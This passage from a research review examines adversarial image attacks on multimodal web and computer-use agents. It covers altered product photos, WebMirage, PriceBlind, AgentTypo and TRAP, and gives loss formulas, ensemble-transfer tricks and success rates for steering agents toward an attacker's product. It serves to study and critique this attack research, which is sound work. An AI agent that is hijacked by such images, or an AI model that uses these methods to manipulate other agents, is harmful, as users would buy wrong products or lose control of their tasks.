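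Zooming in on the image may not help either. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models that do some of their intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of words. In one example, a model zoomed in on part of an almost invisibly altered image and highlighted it, but still answered incorrectly. Zooming in also enlarges the altered pixels, which could make the attack on an agent stronger, since the encoder attack worked better when the photo filled more of the page.

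All of these image tests used single pictures, but a web page can contain other evidence for a model to reason about. If a listing's title correctly says a phone is black, the agent can compare the title with the photo. Accurate text like this weakened the encoder attack in Wu and colleagues' test with four pictures on a blank page.

Accurate text was much less useful against an attacker with full access to the model. McDonald and colleagues asked models about the colour, shape or texture of an object, included a true description in the prompt, and told the models to follow the text if it conflicted with the image. At a budget of 16/255, the attacker needed an average of 5.7 optimisation steps to make LLaVA-1.5 give a chosen wrong answer without the description, and 7.0 steps when the prompt repeated it five times. For FARE, the average rose from 19 to 27 steps, and Delta2 withstood all 100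 steps even without the description. A seller attacking a closed commercial model can't compute changes this precisely, so true text on the page should protect that model better than it protected LLaVA.

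## Does a misled judgement become a completed action?

An agent that mistakes a black phone for a white one has not yet harmed its user. It still has to select the phone, write a command its software can parse, and get through several more pages before it places an order. An attack can fail at any of these steps, so misleading a model about a photo is easier than getting an agent to buy the wrong product.

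### From the model's answer to the click

The model in a web agent writes a free-form answer, for example that the next action is to click element 21 because it matches the product. According to Han and colleagues, the software then searches this answer for a few fixed patterns, keeps the element's label and the type of action, and discards everything else. It looks up the element with that label and clicks it.

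The model's reasoning therefore affects the browser only through a few characters. A model can write that the seller's phone is the best match and still click on something else if it gives the wrong label. Labels change from page to page. If the shop re-ranks its results, the seller's phone may move from element 21 to element 34, and an attack that makes the model write "21" will select another product. The encoder attack avoids this problem because it changes only what the photo seems to show and leaves the model to find the label.

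### The chance of meeting the photo

Wu and colleagues started every adversarial task on the page with the trigger image. Their success rates therefore apply only to agents that have already reached that page, and a seller on a real marketplace can't count on that. Suppose 30% of the agents shopping for a white phone open a page with the seller's listing, and the attack succeeds on 21% of those. The share of all these agents that it misleads is

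0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063, or about 6%.

That is about 63 out of 1,000 agents. If the listing ranks so low that only 2% of agents reach it, the number falls to about four. So a seller's search ranking can matter as much as the quality of the altered photo.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, calculates its overall success rates in the same way. It multiplies the share of attempts that plant a false memory by the share of planted memories that the agent retrieves, and by the share of retrieved memories that it uses. The result is correct only if each rate is measured only on the cases that passed the previous stage.

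An agent that starts on the trigger page also receives the altered image at its first step. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested the effect of timing with planted text in 20 scenarios. Its estimates imply that the attack succeeded about 59% of the time when the text was in the first position, 23% in the second and 14% in the third. Some of this decline is probably again due to exposure, since an agent that finishes early never reaches text planted later. The study is small and did not use altered photos, but it suggests that the 2024 rates may be too high for photos that an agent sees late in a task.

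### Single steps and whole tasks in 2024

In the first version of their study, Wu and colleagues reported a step score for single actions by the agent and a whole-task score based on how the task ended. Each cell in the table gives the step score followed by the whole-task score.

| Agent | Attack | Illusioning | Misdirection | User's goal, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with captions | Captioner | 79% → 75% | 59% → 57% | 89% → 82% |
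| Gemini 1.5 Pro with captions | Captioner | 59% → 56% | 29% → 28% | 62% → 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus with captions | Captioner | 70% → 58% | 52% → 45% | 66% → 61% |
| GPT-4V | Encoder | 21% → 21% | – | 65% → 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Encoder | 17% → 12% | – | 49% → 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Encoder | 20% → 18% | – | 53% → 46% |

Most attacks' success rates fell by five points or fewer between the step and the whole task. The exception was Claude with captions, where they fell by 12 points for illusioning and 7 for misdirection. Agents' scores also fell by up to 7 points without an attack, so many of the attacks that failed after the step probably failed for the same reasons as ordinary tasks. According to an appendix to the first version, the main results use step scores to reduce calls to the commercial models. But the main figures, such as 75% and 57% for GPT-4V, match the whole-task scores.

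Misled agents often fail to finish what an attacker wants. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test of text attacks, found that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the planted instruction had misled them. *MUZZLE* (2026) records a separate outcome, partial success, when an agent adopts the attacker's goal but doesn't complete it. Wu and colleagues' whole-task scores count such a run as a failure for the attacker.

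### An attack that aims at the click

Han and colleagues measured the effect of image size with WebMirage, an attack published in October 2026. It alters a photo so that the agent clicks the attacker's item. The attacker needs full access to the agent's code and model only while making the image. During the test, they control only the photo and can't adapt it to the page or the user's request.

The attack first identifies where on a page the photo might appear. On a page of search results, these places are the product cards of similar size. At each step of its search, the attack puts the photo in one of these places at random and fills the others with pictures of comparable products. It also rebuilds the list of labelled elements so that the model's target answer always contains the label of the attacker's item in that arrangement.

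Han and colleagues then worked out which parts of the model's answer matter. They traced the agent's code from the answer to the browser command and kept only the tokens that affect the command. If *a*₁, …, *a*_K are those tokens, the attacker looks for the change δ to the photo *x* that gives the smallest value of

E_{k,z} [ −(1/K) Σⱼ log P(*a*ⱼ | *x* + δ in place *k*, with neighbours *z*) ],  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

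Here E_{k,z} is the average over arrangements of the page, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the page and the text already written. Suppose, for illustration, that the command is a single token with a probability of 0.9 in one arrangement and 0.1 in another. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so nearly all of the average comes from the arrangement where the attack fails. The search therefore reduces the average mainly by making the attack work there too.

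Targeting only the command instead of the model's whole answer shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The search converged after an average of 441 rounds with the command alone, but hadn't converged after 1,500 with the whole answer.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on 2,250 tasks, with 1,710 on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and 540 on VisualWebArena's shop. On the public sites, they swapped the photo inside their own browser, so no altered image reached the companies or their customers. They used only tasks that the agent completed without an attack by choosing an item other than the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser then clicked the attacker's item. Because every success is a change from the agent's original choice, this largely excludes the accidental successes that may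 have inflated the 2024 rates.

The table compares WebMirage with two earlier attacks that Han and colleagues adapted to the same tasks. Chameleon, the attack from *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, always targets the same output. SeeAct and WebVoyager are general-purpose research agents.

| Agent | WebMirage | Chameleon | Adapted 2024 attack |
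|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0% | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| WebVoyager | 85.4% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| VisualWebArena agent, accessibility tree | 96.2% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| VisualWebArena agent, numbered screenshot | 95.8% | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Average | 91.9% | 17.4% | 12.1% |

The 91.9% average gives each agent equal weight, although the first two faced about three times as many tasks. Weighting by task gives 89.7%. These rates were also measured on page arrangements that the search had used. On new arrangements, success with SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on Care.com.

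The perturbation budget made a larger difference. On shopping tasks, average success was 73.2% with a budget of 8/255, 93.8% with 16/255 and 98.9% with 32/255.

Agents picked the altered item in only 1.8% to 3.0% of decisions when it was visible but irrelevant to the user's request. An altered photo of a guitar would therefore rarely mislead an agent looking for a babysitter, but it could lead an agent shopping for a guitar to buy that one.

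### After the wrong click

Han and colleagues also ran SeeAct from the user's request to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider. The attack succeeded 90.0% of the time at the attacked step and 86.9% of the time over the whole task. SeeAct ran the 1,710 tasks on each of five models, for a total of 8,550 runs. The agent clicked the attacker's item in about 7,695 of them, and 265 of those runs failed later.

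Han and colleagues traced the cause of each failure. A login requirement stopped 115 runs, a pop-up stopped 84, and a network problem stopped 41. In the remaining 25, or about one run in 300, the agent abandoned the attacker's item without any outside obstacle.

The gap is probably small because the later pages no longer show the competing products. Once the agent has opened the wrong listing, it follows the user's request to buy something and moves towards the checkout. The remaining steps are the same as in a purchase without an attack. Han and colleagues also kept only tasks that the agent could complete.

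An attack can fail at more points when the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's task. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted visible messages on nine test websites to make agents change account settings, send messages or complete transactions that the user hadn't requested. They recorded whether an agent clicked the planted link or button separately from whether it completed the attacker's goal. After the click, the agent also had to follow a second planted message on the next page for the attack to succeed. The change had to still be in place at the end, so an agent that undid it before then did not count as hijacked.

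Counting only the first click would record attacks that fail at these later stages as successes. For WebMirage, it would have raised the success rate by just 3.1 points. In the 2024 study, too, few goal misdirection attacks that succeeded at the single step failed over the whole task, perhaps because some of those goals, such as upvoting a post, take only an action or two.

An attack that fails to achieve the attacker's goal can still harm the user by making their task fail, and attack success rates don't count these failures. Across eight agents and five types of attack, Huang and colleagues achieved the attacker's goal in 20.4% of runs, while the agents' success at their users' tasks fell from 61.9% to 44.4%.

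### The same image with another request

A seller has to upload the altered photo before knowing what a user will ask for. Han and colleagues therefore made each image with one set of requests and tested it with another, so WebMirage's 91.9% was measured on requests the image wasn't prepared for.

In another test, the user's goal stayed the same and only the wording of the request changed. GPT-5.5 rewrote each request 30 times, for example asking for an affordable guitar in a bright color instead of one that was "not too expensive". WebMirage's average success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.8%.

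### The same image with another model

WebMirage requires access to the model, so an attacker can use it against a closed model only through transfer. Han and colleagues made images using one open model and tested them, unchanged, on others.

| Image made on | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| **Closely related models** | | |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
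| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| **Different model families** | | |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |

The related models largely share their vision encoders and the software that prepares images for them. Attacks made on a public model are therefore likely to keep working after a developer fine-tunes it or moves to its next version.

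Images transferred between model families often influenced the model without changing what it clicked. Han and colleagues made images on Phi-3 Vision and tested them on LLaVA-1.6, where the average loss for the attacker's command fell from 1.275 to 0.733. If this is the loss per token, as in the formula above, the typical probability of a token in the command rose from about 28% to 48%. Yet the agent clicked the attacker's item only 15% of the time. If the agent always writes its most probable answer, making the attacker's command more probable has no effect until it becomes the most probable one.

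None of these tests included a commercial model. The low rates between families suggest that WebMirage would seldom work on an agent built on GPT or Claude, but they aren't an upper limit, because Han and colleagues made each image using a single model. Wu and colleagues' encoder attack worked much better with four encoders than with one, so an image computed on several families of open agents might also transfer better, though it would be harder to make.

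### Two later tests of the 2024 attack

In their comparison, Han and colleagues found that the adapted 2024 attack succeeded 8.9% to 15.6% of the time, far below the 75% that the captioner attack reached in 2024. But they changed too much for the result to count as a replication.

Han and colleagues altered the photo given to the VisualWebArena agents so that BLIP-2 would caption it with an instruction to choose the attacker's item. This resembles the original captioner attack, but the policy model that received the caption was CogVLM, an open model, instead of GPT-4V. CogVLM seems to have been poor at following planted instructions of any kind. When Han and colleagues wrote an instruction directly into the item's text, it worked only 9.6% of the time with the accessibility tree and 4.8% with the numbered screenshot. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o acted on planted text in 40% of tasks. The weak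 result may therefore be due more to CogVLM than to the altered images.

SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so for those agents Han and colleagues targeted the policy model's written reasoning instead, which Wu and colleagues had never done. Han and colleagues did not test the encoder attack, so their figures don't show how well it works today.

They argue that earlier image attacks do poorly because they target the model's text rather than the action the browser carries out. This may explain the results on SeeAct and WebVoyager, where a model could describe the attacker's item favorably and still output a different label. It can't explain why the original attacks did better, since Wu and colleagues also scored what the agent had done by the end of the task.

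Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to the original study in *AgentTypo*. They used 77 adversarial tasks from VisualWebArena-Adv and the same commercial models, in an agent that captions its own images. They compared the 2024 image attack, which they describe as using CLIP as its surrogate, with their own, which places readable text inside the picture. These were the success rates when the attacker could change only the image:

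| Model | 2024 image attack | Visible text in the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14% | 31% |

The 23% for GPT-4o is close to the 19% that Wu and colleagues measured for a GPT-4o agent that captioned its own images. With 77 tasks, chance alone can shift such a rate by about nine points either way, so the two results are compatible.

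However, the two studies define success differently. Li, Cao and colleagues ran each attack three times and counted it only if all three runs gave the attacker the intended result. This rule is demanding, since an attack that works 80% of the time would pass only 0.8³ = 51% of the time if the runs are independent. Li, Cao and colleagues also had a language model score the outcome from 0 to 1 and required a score above 0.8. They report that failed attacks consistently scored below 0.5, and they validated the scores with human review and automated checks. Wu and colleagues instead wrote a specific check for each task.

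The kind of false information made a large difference. The 2024 attack never made an agent report a wrong email address, while visible text did so 65% of the time. This fits the design of the encoder attack, which has no good way to convey an exact string of characters. For a wrong location, the rates were 12% and 75%. The rates for a wrong colour, 14% and 42%, are harder to explain. Li, Cao and colleagues say the 2024 attack works only for simple attributes such as colour, yet its success rate for colour was below its average for GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

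Visible text also has advantages that the 2024 attack lacks. It isn't subject to the limit of 16 levels per pixel, and the attacker could revise the wording up to 20 times after seeing how the agent responded. These revisions may not have mattered much, since Li, Cao and colleagues reached 41% with GPT-4o just by placing the 2024 attack's prompts in the image as text. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the message readable. Readable text is also easier for people to notice, and Li, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that high success rates currently require fairly conspicuous text. A seller who wants to be able to deny tampering with a photo would have to accept the hidden change's lower success rate.

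## Can altered product images change what a shopping agent buys?

An agent can misread a photo and still buy the right product if the request depends on something the page states in text, such as the price. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested whether an altered photo can make an agent buy the wrong product even then. In their attack, PriceBlind, the user asks for the cheapest item, the page offers a cheap product and an expensive one, and the attacker alters the photo of the expensive one.

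### An expensive product for a user who wants the cheapest

Qian and Kang built 200 test pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. The cheap items cost $10 to $50 and the expensive ones $200 to $2,000, so an agent that compared prices could easily tell them apart. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, half the limit in the 2024 study.

The attacker computes the change on open multimodal models, which serve as surrogates, and tries to make the sum of two losses as small as possible. The first is the action loss:

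L_action = −Σₘ *w*ₘ log *P*ₘ(click on the expensive item | altered screenshot, request).

Here *P*ₘ is the probability that surrogate *m* outputs the screen coordinates of the expensive item, and *w*ₘ is the weight the attacker gives to that surrogate. The captioner attack has the same form, but its target is a caption instead of a click.

Qian and Kang found that this loss alone often failed, which they put down to the agent reading the price. They therefore added a second loss, which moves the photo's vector towards those of cheap goods. They collected photos of 500 simple items costing less than $20, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies, and averaged their vectors. If *c* is this average, *e* the altered photo's vector and *e*₀ the original photo's vector, the loss for one surrogate's vision encoder is

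L_dec = 1 − cos(*e*, *c*) + 0.5 cos(*e*, *e*₀).

This is close to the encoder attack's formula, with photos in place of the two texts. Suppose an expensive coffee machine starts with a similarity of 0.3 to the cheap goods and, necessarily, 1 to itself. The loss is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the altered pixels change the similarities to 0.6 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

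In white-box tests on two phone agents, the attack succeeded on 82% of pages with Mobile-Agent-v2 (running on Qwen-VL-Chat) and 79% with AppAgent (running on LLaVA-1.6). Without an attack, each agent chose the expensive item on 4% of pages. Random noise of the same size raised Mobile-Agent-v2's rate only to 7%, so a slightly degraded photo does not explain the effect. The rate was 45% when the attack used only the action loss and 39% when it used only the second loss.

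An ordinary seller could not use the action loss, because it requires a screenshot of the page and the position of the item on it. Qian and Kang acknowledge that their attacker is therefore stronger than a merchant who uploads a photo in advance. The second loss needs only the photo, but they report its effect separately for just one agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, and the attacker had full access to that agent's model.

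### One surrogate or two

Qian and Kang then showed the same kind of page to three commercial models from 2024. The table gives the share of pages on which each model chose the expensive item.

| Change to the page | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| PriceBlind, made on Qwen-VL | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| PriceBlind, made on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% | 39% | 35% |
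| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Visible pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |

Images made on LLaVA-1.6 alone fooled GPT-4o on 16% of pages. The rate for images made on both surrogates together was therefore higher than the sum of their separate rates. Adding a third surrogate raised the rate only to 43%, and adding a fourth raised it to 45%.

WebMirage might therefore also transfer better if its images were optimised on an ensemble of models, though ensembles do not always help. Seip and Hein optimised one image on three open models at once, and it had almost no effect on the small commercial models they tested. Their attack had a different objective, and the pictured product competed with four similar ones at positions the attacker could not predict, whereas Qian and Kang's attacker faced one competing product and knew the layout.

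Their commercial models also had a simpler task than a shopping agent does. Each received one screenshot and returned the position of one click. It did not open the product's page or reach a checkout, where the price would have appeared again.

PriceBlind used complete open models that read a page and choose a click. These give the attacker more information than vision encoders alone, but the advantage was small. In Qian and Kang's own comparison, X-Transfer, an earlier attack computed on CLIP encoders, succeeded on 36% of pages with GPT-4o and 32% with Gemini. PriceBlind's success rate with GPT-4o was five points higher, a difference of ten pages out of 200 that could be chance. Qian and Kang give few details of how they adapted X-Transfer to this task, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

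### Did the picture override the price?

Qian and Kang propose that models suffer from "visual dominance hallucination", in which a picture outweighs a price that the model has read correctly. They examined the agent's written reasoning in some of the successful attacks. In 45% of cases, the agent acknowledged the high price but still presented the item as good value or the basic option. In 30%, it ignored the price, and in 25%, it attributed a neighbouring item's price to the expensive one.

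Only the 45% clearly fit the proposal. An agent that matches a product to the wrong price has relied on price text but misread the page. Qian and Kang warn that their inspection was not systematic and that a model's stated reasons may be rationalisations.

Their other evidence comes from attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes when a model computes its next word. In Qwen-VL, the attack raised the picture's share of attention from 0.32 to 0.58 and lowered the price text's share from 0.28 to 0.11. To explain the shift, they use an approximation. If the altered pixels change the picture's internal "key" vector by Δ, its attention weight changes by a factor of about

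exp(*q* · Δ / √*d*),

where *q* is the "query" vector that the model compares with each key, and *d* is the number of entries in it. A change that points in the same direction as *q* therefore attracts more attention. On their account, the picture dominates once its weight exceeds that of the price.

By the paper's own figures, however, the picture already received more attention than the price before the attack (0.32 against 0.28), yet the agent chose the expensive item on only 4% of pages. Greater attention to the picture may accompany the error, but the picture getting more attention than the price can't be the cause.

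The white-box success rate is also poor evidence for the proposal. The action loss rewards any pixel change that produces the desired click, regardless of how it does so. An attacker with full access to a model can often force a particular output, and this reveals little about how the model normally weighs pictures against text.

Two further tests suggest that price still affected the agents' choices. When agents received the page's structure as text along with the screenshot, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 82% for the screenshot alone. In a test of different request wordings, it succeeded about 68% of the time when the user set a strict limit of $50, 91% when the user wanted something "budget-friendly", and 95% when the user wanted the best deal quickly. Agents seem to have given price more weight when the user set a strict limit. But Qian and Kang do not report how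 often agents chose the expensive item for the vaguer requests when the photo was unaltered.

Small differences in their results also need caution. They report a 13% success rate for agents that received only the page's structure, compared with 8% when they left out the second loss. If those agents received no picture, altered pixels can't have caused that increase, so five-point differences elsewhere in the study may also have causes unrelated to the attack.

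The results do support the narrower claim that an altered photo can lead an agent to choose a product whose displayed price rules it out. In Barua and colleagues' terms, strong false evidence from the image would be enough to cause this, even if images did not generally dominate the agent's decisions.

### A changed description and a changed choice

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), mostly from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, measured how altered photos change both a model's description and an agent's choice. Their paper, *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, used a larger version of the encoder attack. At each step, the search draws 12 encoders at random from a pool of 19, which includes many CLIP models and some newer relatives, and averages its gradients over random crops of the photo. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

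They first tried to make models mistake one kind of object for another in everyday photos. This worked on 65.8% of the images with GPT-4o, 62.5% with GPT-4.1, 70.0% with Qwen2.5-VL and 30.0% with Pixtral Large (the last two are open models). With GPT-4.1, the rate ranged from 95% for cats and dogs to 45% for bicycles and motorcycles. Except for Pixtral Large's, the overall rates are close to the 71% that Wu and colleagues reached on GPT-4V for visual attributes with twice the budget. The scoring was lenient, though, since a description could count as a success if it only stopped naming the original object. Every rate for a single pair of objects is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 images per pair.

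Jiang and colleagues then tested whether altered photos changed an agent's choice. For each test, they took a feature that shoppers often search for, such as marble in a table, and altered one item's photo to show it more strongly. The page also showed other items that matched the request. GPT-4.1 chose the altered item 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8% with the original photo. Qwen2.5-VL's rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. In the same test, the 2024 encoder attack raised GPT-4.1's rate only from 7.1% to 8.2% and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged at 4.7%.

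The increase for Qwen is large, but GPT-4.1's seven-point increase could be partly or wholly due to chance, because its two rates without an attack, 11.8% and 7.1%, already differ by nearly five points.

A changed description unsurprisingly had little effect on GPT-4.1's choice, since making a black phone seem white only lets it compete with the phones that really are white. Suppose an altered photo makes an agent identify a seller's black phone as white in 60% of runs, and the agent then picks at random among the phones it identifies as white. The agent picks the seller's phone in 0.6 × 1/2 = 30% of runs if the page has one real white phone, but in 0.6 × 1/8 = 7.5% if it has seven, even though the photo is equally deceptive. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the competing items already matched the request, so the altered photo removed no obstacle to choosing the seller's item.

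### Photos and product descriptions together

The main experiment tested preferences directly. The user made a broad request, such as one for a romantic film or a Bluetooth speaker. All eight items on the page were suitable, and the attacker wanted the agent to pick a particular one.

The encoder attack needs a target text, and it is not obvious what text would make a film poster more appealing to a model. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 suggest candidates, then tested them on an open Qwen model to see which most increased the chance of selection. The best were very general. The target text was "Best" plus the product category, and the negative text was "Skip this". The full attack is not a pure transfer attack, because GPT-4.1 also rewrote the item's description in small steps, using the victim agent's choices as feedback.

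The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's item, first for films and then for shop products. Random selection would give 12.5%.

| Agent's model | 2024 encoder attack | Rewritten description | Rewritten description and altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18% / 19% | 59% / 67% | 59% / 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% / 20% | 53% / 61% | 56% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13% / 11% | 26% / 33% | 32% / 41% |
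| Pixtral Large | 10% / 14% | 38% / 17% | 40% / 21% |

Most of the effect came from the text. Adding the altered photo raised the rate by 0 to 8 points, with an average of 3.5. Each rate is based on 100 rounds, so none of these differences is reliable on its own, but the photo never lowered the rate. The increase was largest for Qwen, perhaps because the researchers had used a Qwen model to choose the target words.

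The combination gives only a modest gain over text alone in Jiang and colleagues' figures, although they present it as much stronger than either method by itself. Sellers already control the product description, and an earlier attack that only added superlatives to it reached 70% with GPT-4.1 in the shop, about the same as the combined attack's 71%.

The subtler changes were much harder to detect. The researchers told GPT-4.1 that someone had manipulated one of the eight items and asked it which one. It chose correctly in 98% of cases when the item had superlatives added, 26% for the combined attack and 20% for the altered photo alone. A random guess would be correct 12.5% of the time.

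### Wrong purchases in a simulated shop

In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small online shop and ran agents on two open seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. A user asked for a type of product, such as a sweater, and the agent worked from screenshots until it bought something or ran out of steps. The perturbation budget for the altered images was 16/255.

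Two of the three attacks, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, had full access to the victim model. Both change the photo in small steps, but projected gradient descent begins from a random starting point. The third attack used the same four CLIP encoders and search procedure as Wu and colleagues' encoder attack, but it had no target text and only made the photo's vectors as different as possible from the original's.

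The table shows how often the agent failed to buy the right product, in 630 trials for each condition.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| CLIP encoders | 66.9% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre calls these attack success rates and defines success as buying the attacker's product. But each published rate equals 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so it also includes every other failure, even those that would have happened without an attack. In one of the study's examples, the user wants trousers, the altered photo shows a sweatshirt, and the agent buys a golf bag. The experiment therefore shows that altered photos can disrupt a purchase, but not that a seller can direct the purchase to their own product. Compared with no attack, the CLIP attack raised the failure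 rate by 57 percentage points with LLaVA and 14 with Qwen.

This gap most likely exists because LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, is one of the four attacked encoders. The attack was therefore partly white-box against LLaVA, but it had to transfer to Qwen2.5-VL, which has a separately trained encoder. A small test by Qian and Kang supports this explanation. PriceBlind's success rate was 82% with a CLIP encoder and between 39% and 52% with three others.

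Image size may also have mattered. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 pixels, which can make the product names in a screenshot unreadable. Qwen2.5-VL accepts larger images, so it could probably read more of the names and use them to correct a misread photo. It also made fewer mistakes when it wasn't under attack. A confused agent counted as a success for the attacker, unlike in Wu and colleagues' study, so the weaker model looked more vulnerable.

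Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen2.5-VL is substantially more robust, but the two white-box attacks are weak evidence for that. Both did worse than the CLIP attack, although an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one working on other models' encoders. The white-box attacks were therefore probably far from the strongest possible.

Better attacks have succeeded against a later Qwen model. Seip and Hein's attention attack made Qwen3-VL choose the attacker's product 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent's prompt, with changes of no more than 8/255. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a task where the user asked for a particular product and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong one. The agent chose the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages (62%). The attack still worked on 31 pages after the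 researchers halved the photo's size, compressed it and enlarged it again, as a website might. The attack required visible changes of up to 64/255, though two people could still recognise the products as accurately as in the original photos.

### A more attractive picture

Another way to influence an agent is to make the product look more desirable. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, did this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and set no limit on how much any pixel could change. They moved an image's CLIP vector towards a description such as "luxury" or "premium quality", then had Stable Diffusion turn the new vector into a picture. If *e* is the new vector, *e*₀ the original one and *t* the description's vector, the search minimises

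λ₁ LPIPS + λ₂ (1 − cos(*e*, *t*)) + λ₃ ‖*D*(*e*) − *D*(*e*₀)‖².

LPIPS estimates how different the new and old pictures look to people. *D* extracts features unrelated to the description, such as the object's structure. So the first and third terms keep the object recognisable, while the second makes it fit the description. The three λ values set how much weight each term gets.

Kang and colleagues placed the altered picture beside three others and had a model choose one. They report a 100% success rate on three open models, LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1. But they counted an attack as successful if the model chose the altered picture in more than 25% of 100 trials, the average share for four pictures, so a picture chosen 26 times counted the same as one chosen 90 times.

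Kang and colleagues also started with pictures they had deliberately made unattractive, so some of the improvement may have come only from making the pictures look normal again. This can't explain the whole effect, because passing the pictures through Stable Diffusion without the search succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. They also report that success stayed high when they raised the 25% threshold.

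TRAP does not need access to the victim's parameters, but it does use the victim's choices. After each round of the search, it tests the new picture against the competing pictures in 100 trials, and it stops when the picture passes the threshold. The search can run for up to 20 rounds, so one picture could require up to 2,000 choices. A seller could run such tests with a public agent, but would have to guess which products would later appear beside theirs.

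TRAP did not work in Seip and Hein's shop, where agents chose the altered pictures 17.6% of the time and the originals 20.7%. Seip and Hein note that the altered pictures often looked unnatural, which may have made the agents less likely to choose them.

### What a product is and how good it seems

Attackers without access to the victim model have found it easier to change what a product seems to be than to make it seem more attractive. This may be because CLIP learned from captions that usually name what is in a picture, so it can represent "a white cellphone" precisely. "Best speaker" does not correspond to any particular visible feature, and two models may associate it with quite different pictures. A change that makes a photo look like the best speaker to CLIP may therefore have little effect on GPT-4.1.

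For an attacker with full access, the order may be reversed. In Seip and Hein's test, Qwen3-VL chose among five suitable garments. Their attack succeeded more often, and with much smaller changes to the photo, than Lin and colleagues' attack, which had to make the same model buy something the user had not requested. This comparison is only suggestive, because the methods differed and Lin and colleagues designed their photos to survive processing by a website. Still, an agent is plausibly easier to influence when no option is clearly wrong.

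A user is also less likely to notice that kind of influence. Someone who asked for a romantic film and gets one has no reason to suspect that a seller influenced the choice, whereas receiving a black phone instead of a white one shows that something went wrong. Researchers can detect the influence only by comparing many choices with and without the altered photo. They have to do this for each product, since Seip and Hein found that agents consistently favoured some unaltered products and avoided others.

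A seller could combine the two approaches, using an altered photo to make an unsuitable product seem suitable and a persuasive description to get it chosen. In the earlier example with seven real white phones, the seller got 7.5% of purchases with the altered photo alone. In Jiang and colleagues' shop, GPT-4.1 chose the item with rewritten text 67% of the time. If the description worked equally well once the seller's phone seemed white, which had a 0.6 chance of happening, the seller's share would be 0.6 × 0.67, or about 40%. None of these studies tested that combination, and a persuasive description may work less well when the agent has misread the product's photo.

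## Do the attacks carry over to desktop agents and to agent memory?

A shopping agent in a browser receives pictures only from the page it has open. A computer-use agent captures the whole screen, so it can also receive pictures from a desktop wallpaper, a social media post or a PDF file, even if those pictures are unrelated to the user's request. It can also do more damage, because it can open programs, change settings and move files.

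*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in such an agent. A screen parser boxes, numbers and lists the elements on the screen, as the script does in Koh and colleagues' web agent, but it works from the screenshot alone. In the study, the parser found 18 elements on a Windows desktop and 62 on a social media page. In Windows Agent Arena, the test environment used, the policy model writes its next action as Python code, which the software runs. An attacker who controls what the model writes can therefore do anything on the computer that the agent can.

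Other computer-use agents output the screen coordinates of a click. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack that alters a screenshot so that the model clicks outside the right element or inside one the attacker chose. For a seller, fixed coordinates have the same drawback as a fixed element number, because the product may appear elsewhere on the page.

Seip and Hein avoided the problem by targeting the model's attention instead of its answer. If *A*_screen is the attention that the model gives to the whole screenshot while writing its answer, and *A*_photo is the part that falls on the seller's photo, their attack raises the average of

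log(*A*_photo / *A*_screen).

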